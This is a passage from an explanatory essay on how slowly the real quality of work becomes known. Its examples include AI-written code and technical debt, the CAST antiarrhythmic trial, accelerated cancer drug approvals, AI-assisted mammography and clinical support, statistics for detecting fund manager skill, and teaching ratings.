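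Establishing why somebody changed a line is even harder. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rules that look for keywords in the developer's description of a change scored 0.38. Language models scored around 0.7, which is about how well two people agree with each other. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on which kind of label they used. Xia and Miller had combined rules with a language model, and their labels closely matched one author's judgment on 100 changes. Xia and Miller's finding could still be right, but it needs a replication with better labels.

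None of these studies follows agent code for much longer than a year, because agents contributed little before 2025. Three-year redesigns like the one in the earlier 1,000-patch example have not happened yet.

### Whole projects after adopting AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Development sped up at first, but the gain faded. Meanwhile, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, according to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), and both stayed high. The added warnings and complexity slowed later work.

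*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern with agents. Projects sped up considerably if an agent was their first AI tool, but only a little if their developers already used AI editors. Complexity and warnings rose in both groups.

These two studies rely on static metrics, which did little to explain the failures in CodeThread. But CodeThread compares two versions of a few functions, and a metric that cannot tell which version is better may still detect the effect of thousands of additions across a project. The slowdown in the Cursor projects is also a more direct measure of the delayed harm than any count of warnings. It is less certain that complexity caused the slowdown, since a burst of work can end for many reasons.

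*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, a research plan published before the data are in, so it has no results yet, although its title sounds like one. The researchers plan to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, when AI-written code was not yet a concern, and compare how technical debt builds up over successive releases. They will measure that debt with static metrics, so even the finished study will not show directly how much harder the next change becomes.

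### What a reviewer can see on the day

Human reviewers notice problems that tests miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three widely used Python projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after the figure was adjusted for their strictness. Some of these were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after getting comments.

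The adjustment was necessary because when the same maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Reviewers' decisions are evidently noisy as well as stricter than tests. They are also still immediate ratings, and nobody followed the patches to find out whether the rejected ones would have caused more trouble than the accepted ones.

During review, a careful reader can find duplicated code, tangled conditions, missing tests and departures from the project's conventions. They can also test a function on empty or invalid input, which CodeThread suggests is a better use of time than calculating its complexity. Differences in error handling are fairly easy to identify by comparing the new version with the original. A language model identified them this way in CodeThread, and a human auditor agreed with 48 of the 50 classifications checked.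 But a reviewer of new code normally has no original to compare it with.

Even a reviewer who spots an unusual choice, such as the heartbeat function's early return, often cannot tell whether any later change will depend on it.

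## Medical treatment and advice: early signs can mislead about later health

Doctors often get an early sign of how a treatment is working, such as a steadier heartbeat or a smaller tumour, whereas a programmer reviewing a patch usually has no sign yet of how the next change will go. The danger is that doctors trust the sign too much. A treatment can affect a patient's later health in several ways, and the sign reflects only one of them. If the treatment also does harm in another way, the sign can improve while the patient's prospects get worse.

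The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a diagram by Fleming and DeMets of how early signals fail. The signal may play no part in causing the damage, as when a pill brings down a fever but the infection continues. The disease may cause damage in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one that involves the signal. The treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. Early signals can also make a good treatment look useless. The review *Surrogate endpoints* gives the example of interferon gamma, which protected people with an inherited immune disorder from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain the benefit.

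### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, early beats. Certain drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them also prevented deaths.

Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to the registry entry reproduced by Veeva. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. By the end of March 1989, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. A doctor going by the monitor would have counted all 1,727 as successes. Only they went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them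 to a drug or a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published the final count:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
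|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died of irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Echt and colleagues could not explain why. A later review, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, lists some possible explanations. One is that the drugs slow the electrical signal as it crosses the heart, which makes it easier for the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm.

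The other signs that doctors were watching gave no warning, because fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and chest pain were about equally common in both groups. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, either. After a year, 90% of the patients on the drugs were alive, compared with 95% of those on a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). A cardiologist who gave the drugs to 20 such patients would expect two deaths in a year instead of one, and would probably blame both on the patients' weak hearts. The part of the trial that tested moricizine continued until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it, also because of excess deaths.

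A smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine patients on the drug and one on the placebo had died. Among the patients whose heartbeats could still be recorded in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug worked against irregular heartbeats, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. But the recordings excluded patients who had died, so the drug may have looked better partly because the worst cases were missing.

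### Cancer drugs approved on early signals

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval programme for drugs that treat serious illnesses. It lets companies sell these drugs on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, provided that they run further trials to confirm the benefit.

Sometimes the later evidence agrees with the early evidence. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, give the example of imatinib, which brought large survival gains to some patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. They also estimate the years of life that early access gave to people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults. Three approvals, nivolumab for melanoma and two drugs for lung cancer, account for 68% of the estimated total.

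Most of the other approvals have not been shown to lengthen survival. Naci and colleagues audited 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one drug in one kind of cancer, using results up to November 2024. Trials had found longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33, in 11 cases because the only trials had no comparison group. Early access cost Medicare an estimated \$20.1 billion, of which \$11.9 billion went on uses with no survival benefit.

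Patients care about quality of life as well as survival, so Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counted an improvement in either as a benefit. They studied 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit for 20 and no benefit for 19, and the other 7 had no results yet.

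Some of the drugs with no proven benefit may still help. A trial can be too small to detect a modest gain, and patients in the comparison group sometimes switch to the new drug when their cancer advances, which narrows the difference in survival.

When a cancer drug has early approval, a long wait for regular approval is a mild warning about the drug. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that the median time from early to regular approval was 3.1 years, while the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Among the drugs that gained regular approval, those with a proven survival benefit took about 2.2 years and the rest took 3.7.

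Waiting helps only if someone measures the outcome that matters. In Naci and colleagues' audit, the FDA converted 51 approvals to regular approval, 26 of them based on another early signal. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials. Of these, 25 had shown longer survival by the time of regular approval, and only seven more did over a median of five further years. In terms of the earlier $r(t)$ curve, judgments of these drugs hardly improved with time because little new evidence came in.

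### Mammography with AI

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer know within weeks how many cancers they have found, but it takes about two years to learn how many they missed or which new ones grew before the next screening. Doctors use the term "interval cancers" for those found between screenings.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening by two radiologists or screening with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and decided which scans needed a second radiologist. In the early results, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers they detected by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

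Finding more cancers may not benefit women, because some grow too slowly ever to harm them. If the extra cancers found were dangerous, fewer should turn up later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference is about 11 cancers among some 53,000 women in each group, which could easily be chance.

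The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. This was useful given how much work the AI saved. But ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years, which the trial did not establish.

Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The increase was statistically significant, but much of it follows from the early result that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers. The percentage is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises when radiologists detect more, even if just as many interval cancers turn up later. The extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78%. It will take longer still to find out whether fewer women die of breast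 cancer.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi have tested an AI assistant using both immediate ratings and patients' later health. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but may ignore the advice.

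*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

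| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Patients' results | Not better after 8 days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Could the difference in results be chance? | Yes (p = 0.23) | Yes (p = 0.13 after adjustment) |

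In the randomised trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The ratings clearly improved in both studies, but patients' health may have improved a little or not at all. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would require more than 100,000 patients.

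Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of the patients reached by telephone were not feeling better after eight days. Most of those errors evidently made no difference within the week. Clinicians also ignored much of the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 92% of the AI's outputs mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth.

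Some of the improvement in ratings may reflect better notes rather than better care. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits in place of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to 22%. They suggest this may be because a language model had already checked the same notes during the visit.

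Patients' early reports were also an unreliable guide to the quality of their treatment. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of some of the most valuable corrections. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, found an infant's heart defect with the help of AI Consult. Njeri said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". The infant is now on medication and may need surgery. If Njeri had missed the defect, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

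### Grading answers with a rubric

Benchmarks for medical AI are even further from measuring patients' health, since nobody acts on the answers. For example, for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations, listing what a good answer should include or avoid. A language model then checks each answer against its rubric.

Rubrics work well for faults visible in the answer itself. A rubric can penalise an answer that recommends a drug known to be dangerous in early pregnancy, an error that AI Consult failed to prevent in one visit. It can also require an answer to recognise an emergency. In Korom and colleagues' study, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The software was running silently in the background and had produced several red alerts calling for closer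 checks of the heart and lungs. A grader with a rubric could have caught the missing checks the same day.

In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, clinicians newly diagnosed 285 patients with high blood pressure, but only 59 of those patients started treatment. An answer that identified the condition and recommended the right pill would earn full marks on a rubric whether or not the patient started treatment. Whether the patient fills the prescription, keeps taking the pills or suffers a side effect next year depends partly on the advice, but only follow-up can show it. Physicians also disagree about the quality of care during the visit itself. When two of them rated the same visit in Korom and colleagues' study, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance.

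A defender of rubrics can argue that most routine medical advice rests on completed trials. This argument is strong for common conditions with well-tested treatments, where an immediate rating by a well-informed physician can be a good guide to final quality. In 1988, for example, a physician grading an answer that recommended flecainide after a heart attack might reasonably have approved it. Today a grader can reject it in seconds, because CAST found that the drug increased deaths among the heart attack survivors it studied.

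The argument is weaker for patients who differ more from those in the trial. CAST enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) says that CAST's results justified a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, but that doctors then applied those results to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. A grader using a rubric based on that practice could mark down advice that would have helped.

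Old trials help least with new treatments. After CAST, researchers tested d-sotalol in similar patients. The drug acts on the heart's rhythm by a different mechanism, but they stopped this trial early too, when 5.0% of the patients on d-sotalol had died, compared with 3.1% on the placebo. Someone who knew about CAST had reason to suspect that d-sotalol might be harmful, but still needed the new trial to find out whether it was.

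## Financial advice: how many years separate skill from luck

Investors get their results much sooner than cancer researchers do. A fund publishes its price every day, and clients care about the gain or loss itself, so nobody needs a surrogate for it. But over a day, and over most single years, luck affects a portfolio's return far more than its manager's skill does. The feedback latency is therefore the long period needed for luck to average out.

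Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth College and a director of the fund company Dimensional, splits every return into a part that investors could have expected and a surprise. In *Five Things I Know about Investing* (2022), he writes that surprises typically dominate over three, five, ten and even 20 years. A client's wealth at retirement includes the surprises, but someone choosing a manager wants to know about the part that will recur. Researchers call this part alpha, the return a manager can be expected to earn above a comparable passive investment, such as a fund that holds the whole market. In this section, final quality means true alpha.

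### How long a record has to be

Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of $\alpha$ a year, and this excess return has a yearly volatility (standard deviation) of $\sigma$. The average over $n$ independent years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is the typical size of the gap between the observed average and the true one. The t-statistic is the observed average divided by its standard error, so its expected value is about

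$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \text{IR} \cdot \sqrt{n},$$

where IR, the information ratio, is $\alpha/\sigma$. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, because a manager without skill would land that far from zero, in one direction or the other, only about 5% of the time. The record must therefore last

$$n = \left(\frac{2}{\text{IR}}\right)^2 \text{ years.}$$

Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill* works through an example that French gave on a podcast. A manager beats the market by 5% a year, with a volatility of 20%. The information ratio is therefore 0.25, and separating skill from luck would take 64 years. Yet that advantage is large enough to leave a client with twice as much money as the market would have after about 15 years.

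Most funds stay closer to the market than this, with smaller advantages and smaller swings. Advisor.ca gives 6% as a typical volatility for the excess returns of US share funds. At that volatility, a manager who beats the market by 2% a year needs a 36-year record to separate skill from luck.

Even these waits are too short for most purposes. When the expected t-statistic is 2, the observed one is about as likely to fall below 2 as above it, so after 64 years a client has only an even chance of recognising the skill of French's manager. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. A power of 80% requires an expected t-statistic of 2.80, which is 0.84 above the exact threshold of 1.96, so the wait becomes $2.80^2/\text{IR}^2 = 7.84/\text{IR}^2$ years.

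| Information ratio | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.33 | 36 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

Few managers belong in the bottom row of the table. Firstlinks' *Making sense of performance statistics* suggests that a ratio of 0.5 over more than ten years deserves respect. Higher ratios are common over short periods, because a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of achieving a ratio of 1 in a given year.

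These figures also depend on excess returns following a roughly bell-shaped curve. Some strategies earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a large amount, much as an insurer does. For example, a strategy that gains 2% in 19 years out of 20 and drops 40% in the other loses slightly on average, but 60% of its ten-year records look perfect because they contain no bad year. Firstlinks advises investors to look more closely at any manager who reports a ratio of 3.

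### Why more bets help and daily prices do not

A year has about 252 trading days, so daily prices might seem to supply 252 times as much evidence as yearly ones. However, splitting the year into days divides the average advantage by 252 and the volatility by only $\sqrt{252}$. After $n$ years of daily data, the expected t-statistic is

$$\frac{\alpha/252}{\sigma/\sqrt{252}} \cdot \sqrt{252\,n} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\sqrt{n},$$

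the same as before. In fact, if returns are measured in logarithms, their average depends only on the first and last prices, and everything in between cancels out. Daily prices do give a better estimate of volatility. A client can therefore learn within months how bumpy a fund is, but may need decades to learn whether it is any good.

More decisions do shorten the wait, provided that they are independent. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" gives the approximation

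$$\text{IR} \approx \text{IC} \cdot \sqrt{B},$$

where IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens, and $B$ is the number of independent bets per year. Combining this with the formula for 80% power shows that the manager must make $7.84/\text{IC}^2$ bets in total, however long that takes. For a correlation of 0.05, which is slightly better than guessing, the total is 3,136. At 25 bets a year this takes 125 years, and at 400 a year it takes eight. A manager who buys 50 oil companies because oil looks cheap has made little more than one bet.

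Clients who can see a manager's trades as well as the returns have more evidence for judging skill. Iskoz and Wang (2003), in *How to Tell if a Money Manager Knows More?*, propose checking whether prices behave differently after the manager takes a large position than after a small one. In their simulated example, a manager with slight but real foresight trades on it too aggressively. The portfolio's return relative to its volatility falls to about that of a manager who knows nothing, but the positions still predict next week's price. The manager's foresight has a correlation of at most 0.1 with weekly returns. By Grinold's arithmetic, detecting it would take 784 weekly bets, which is 15 years if the manager bets on one share each week, or a year and a half with ten unrelated shares.

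### Choosing the best of thousands

Clients tend to notice a manager because of a good record, after passing over thousands of others, whereas the calculation so far assumes they picked the manager in advance. If 3,156 funds all had an alpha of zero, about 79 of them would still have a t-statistic above 1.96. To limit the chance of even one fund passing by luck to 5%, an investor would have to require a t-statistic of about 4.2. With that threshold, an 80% chance of detecting a skilled manager takes about $25/\text{IR}^2$ years, or 100 years at an information ratio of 0.5.

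A higher bar also excludes more skilled managers. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) weighs the two errors against each other and finds that existing methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform.

With a lower threshold, most of the funds that look skilled may be lucky. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) illustrates this with a population in which 75% of funds just earn back their costs, 23% do worse and 2% beat the market by 3.8% a year after costs. An investor who picks every fund with a t-statistic above 1.65 selects about 5.6% of the population. But 3.75% of all funds pass by luck alone, so two out of three of those selected only earn back their costs.

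### What studies of mutual funds have found

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, asked what the records of US share funds would look like if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. They took 3,156 actively managed funds from January 1984 to September 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns to make its true alpha zero. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. Using the same months for every fund preserved the tendency of funds to rise and fall together. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated funds with the real ones.

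After costs, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. At the 90th percentile, the t-statistic was 1.01 for the real funds and averaged 1.30 in the simulations. Funds at that level had typically beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but Fama and French conclude that most of them had a negative true alpha. Only the top 3% or so did about as well as they would have if every manager could cover costs. Some of those managers probably had skill, but nobody could distinguish them from the lucky ones.

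Funds showed more sign of skill before the costs in their expense ratios were deducted. Fama and French estimate that true alphas were spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so roughly one fund in six had an alpha above 1.25%. The data are consistent with a standard deviation between 0.75% and 1.75%, a fairly precise estimate because it draws on thousands of funds. For a single fund's alpha, the standard error averaged 3.4% a year, from records that averaged a little over nine years. With that much error, the correlation between measured and true alpha, the $r(t)$ of the earlier latency curve, is only about 0.35. Researchers can therefore estimate how much skill there is in the industry long before clients can identify the skilled managers.

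Barras and colleagues estimated the share of skilled funds among 2,076 US funds between 1975 and 2006. For each fund, they calculated a p-value, the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have a t-statistic at least as extreme. Among funds with zero alpha, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of very good or very bad funds should cluster near 0. Doubling the share of funds with p-values above 0.5 therefore gives a rough estimate of the share with zero alpha. After costs, they estimated that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. Before expenses, 9.6% had positive alpha.

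The method is valid only if skilled funds rarely have high p-values, which is doubtful when records are short and noisy. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested it on simulated funds with known alphas. The method classified 65% of the funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha, and even 200 years of data might not have been enough for accurate estimates. They also point out that the original results are inconsistent, with three-quarters of funds having zero alpha after expenses but only 9.6% having positive alpha before expenses. Since expenses average about 1% a year, at least three-quarters should have positive alpha before expenses.

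Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied that with data up to 2018 and other changes, the method misses 32% of funds with an alpha of 2%. This is a large improvement but still a high miss rate. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's test also makes skill harder to detect, because of how it treats funds with short histories. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too easily. When Harvey and Liu corrected the method, their estimate fell between those of the two studies.

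The best case that skill is widespread among fund managers comes from measuring it in dollars. A manager who beats the market by 2% with \$40 million earns clients \$800,000 a year before fees, while one who beats it by 0.2% with \$10 billion earns them \$20 million. The second manager has a lower alpha but extracts far more money from the market. *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras, 2022) finds that this "value added" is positive for most funds, and that great investment ideas are hard to scale up.

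Two of those three researchers also worked on the study that found only 0.6% of funds skilled after costs. Both results can be right, because successful managers attract money until their best ideas run out, and their companies charge fees on all of it. Only the return after fees matters to a client. Fama and French found that active funds as a whole trailed passive benchmarks by 0.8% to 1.0% a year, which is about equal to their expenses. Some evidence suggests that clients could have done better by choosing carefully. Barras and colleagues built a portfolio each year from the funds least likely to have been lucky, and it beat its benchmark by 1.45% a year from 1980 to 2006.

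### Persistence in the latest rankings

Skill should last longer than luck, so another approach is to check whether the best funds stay on top. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues do this every year for S&P Dow Jones Indices, whose indexes passive funds use. Their *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that all 164 US large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 had dropped out of it by 2023. Of the 334 in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there every year through 2025, fewer than the 6.25% expected by chance.

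Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance alone.

Even a skilled manager would usually fail this kind of five-year test, whose result Ganti and colleagues treat as evidence that success is mostly luck. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 beats the benchmark in about 69% of years, but beats it five years in a row only 16% of the time.

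Independent luck does not explain the rankings well either. Among large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to December 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three, compared with only 6% of those previously in the top quarter. If each fund's luck were independent, both figures would have been close to 25%, or slightly lower because some funds closed or changed style. Whole groups of funds probably held similar shares, which fell out of favour and recovered together. If so, hundreds of funds provide far fewer independent trials than their number suggests.

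Both sides in this debate have a stake in the outcome. S&P benefits when investors choose index funds. A trade body for investment advisers supported a study that challenges S&P's related scorecard of active funds. *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (Investment Adviser Association, 2026) reports that the study shows the scorecard substantially understates the funds' performance. The scorecard's latest edition (S&P Dow Jones Indices) reports that 67% of large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025.

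### What a client can check on the day

Personal financial advice is mostly about how much to save, which accounts to use, how much risk to take and when the client can afford to stop working, rather than how to beat the market. An independent expert can judge much of this advice as soon as the client receives it.

Fees are the simplest case because they are stated in the contract. A reviewer can see immediately that an adviser has recommended an expensive fund when a nearly identical cheap one exists. If \$100,000 grows by 5% a year for 30 years, an extra fee of 1% a year reduces its final value from about \$432,000 to about \$324,000. If a manager's skill added the same 1% a year, with a volatility of 6%, it would take 282 years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

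A reviewer can also see at once whether a client's savings are diversified. French gives the example of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after about a decade of great success. Many employees had most of their retirement savings in Enron shares, and lost their jobs and savings together. Anyone who looked at their accounts in 2000 could have pointed out the danger, even though a client judging by results would have been delighted with advice to hold the shares.

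The portfolio should also fit the client's plans. French describes a client who had ordered a yacht from an Italian shipyard and owed payments in euros. The adviser bought government bonds that would pay out the amount due on each date. A couple about to buy their first home should probably move the money for it out of shares. A reviewer can check this fit from a list of what the client owns and owes, and can calculate the tax on a proposed sale from the current rules.

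Conflicts of interest are harder to see in a single recommendation, since an adviser can usually find some reason to recommend the fund that pays a commission. A regulator can test for them by sending people to pose as clients who already have low-fee, well-diversified portfolios. If advisers regularly tell these people to switch to expensive funds, the regulator has evidence of a conflict without waiting to see how the funds perform.

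Market timing, moving in and out of shares according to a forecast, is much harder to judge. *Kenneth French on Market Timing, Investor Confidence, and Portfolio Building* compares it to betting on football. Picking the stronger team is not enough, because the bookmaker's point spread already allows for its strength. Share prices likewise reflect what other investors expect, so a correct forecast of a recession earns nothing if everybody else has made it too. Timing also involves few bets, so skill takes a long time to detect. If an adviser makes one call a quarter and the correlation between calls and results is 0.1, it takes 196 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the skill. When the advice is given, a reviewer can still object that the adviser has given no good reason to expect success, and that the trades will incur costs and taxes.

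It also takes decades to find out whether a retirement plan provides enough money. A reviewer can reject a plan that relies on returns of 12% a year or leaves out medical costs. But when a client whose plan passed review runs short, the cause may be a poor plan, a fall in the markets the year they retired, or living to 103. Comparing thousands of clients averages out differences in how long they live, but it does much less to average out market luck, because people who retire in the same year face the same markets.

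### Judging an AI adviser by its first years of returns

An AI adviser that selects investments with a true information ratio of 0.5 would be excellent by the standards of human managers. After three years, it would have about an 81% chance of being ahead of its benchmark, compared with 50% for an adviser with no skill. It would have only about a 14% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 1.96 by then.

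A short record can still expose a terrible adviser. Two years of returns give an 80% chance of detecting one with an information ratio of −2, and a fraud or a ruinous bet may surface sooner, which is part of the case for deferring bankers' bonuses. But clients choosing between two competent advisers will learn very little from three years of returns.

The developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Firstlinks warns that performance figures are useful only if the same team and process were in place throughout, and a model's figures are likewise useful only if the model and its instructions stayed the same. Testing each new version on past markets is quicker, but the outcomes may already be in its training data, as with tests on old patches.

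Nor can a company save much time by running many copies. If the excess returns of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ copies provide as much evidence about their average return as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When 10,000 copies give the same advice in the same market, $\rho$ is 1 and they count as a single trial. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they count as two. Suppose they all recommend technology shares and those shares double. The company then has 10,000 happy clients, but it has learned only that one bet paid off. Mutual funds have a milder form of this problem. In Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's simulations, realistic correlations between funds made the estimated share of skilled funds five times as variable, and simply adding more funds did not make the method more accurate.

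Copies of a model can provide more evidence if they work on unrelated questions. For example, each copy could forecast the next quarter's profits for a different company. Within a year the developer would have thousands of results, though a recession would still affect many of them at once. Good profit forecasts do not guarantee good returns, since share prices may already reflect them, but a model whose forecasts are no better than guesses is unlikely to pick shares well.

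To test personal advice, the developer can invent 1,000 clients with different debts, taxes and plans, and have experts check the model's answers for needless fees, concentrated holdings and tax mistakes. If the model makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, the experts will find about 50 such cases within days, whatever the market does.

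## Teaching and personal advice: when satisfaction and later benefit diverge

The person who rates a lesson or a piece of personal advice is usually the one who received it, whereas an independent expert can check a retirement plan for needless fees. Students know whether a lesson was clear, and people with marriage troubles know whether a conversation comforted them, but they know much less about how the help will benefit them in a year. What makes help pleasant can also make it less useful. A tutor who supplies the answers gets a student through the homework sooner, but the student misses the practice. A good mentor may therefore frustrate the student. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mentors, who put a person's growth ahead of immediate results, with current AI systems.

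In such cases the correlation between ratings and final quality can be negative. Suppose each teacher has a general ability $a$ and a slant $s$ towards work that pays off at once, such as drilling exam questions. This term's results are $a + s$ and next year's are $a - s$. If ability and slant are independent, the covariance between the two results is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a+s,\ a-s) = \operatorname{Var}(a) - \operatorname{Var}(s),$$

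which is negative when teachers differ more in slant than in ability. If students rate teachers by how this term went, their ratings will then favour the teachers who do them less good. This is more likely at a school that hires carefully, because its teachers differ less in ability.

A rating that correlates negatively with final quality is worse than no rating for anyone who takes it at face value. If the correlation is −0.3 and a school promotes the top-rated tenth of its teachers, their final quality will average about half a standard deviation below the mean, which is worse than the school would do by choosing at random. A school that knew the correlation was negative could promote the lowest-rated teachers instead, but teachers would then have a reason to seek low ratings.

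### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Professors are normally hard to compare because students choose their courses, and better students may choose better professors. The US Air Force Academy, however, assigns students to classes at random. Its introductory calculus professors all use the same syllabus and exams. One professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2, so a lenient marker can't favour one class. All students, including humanities majors, must then take courses that build on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics.

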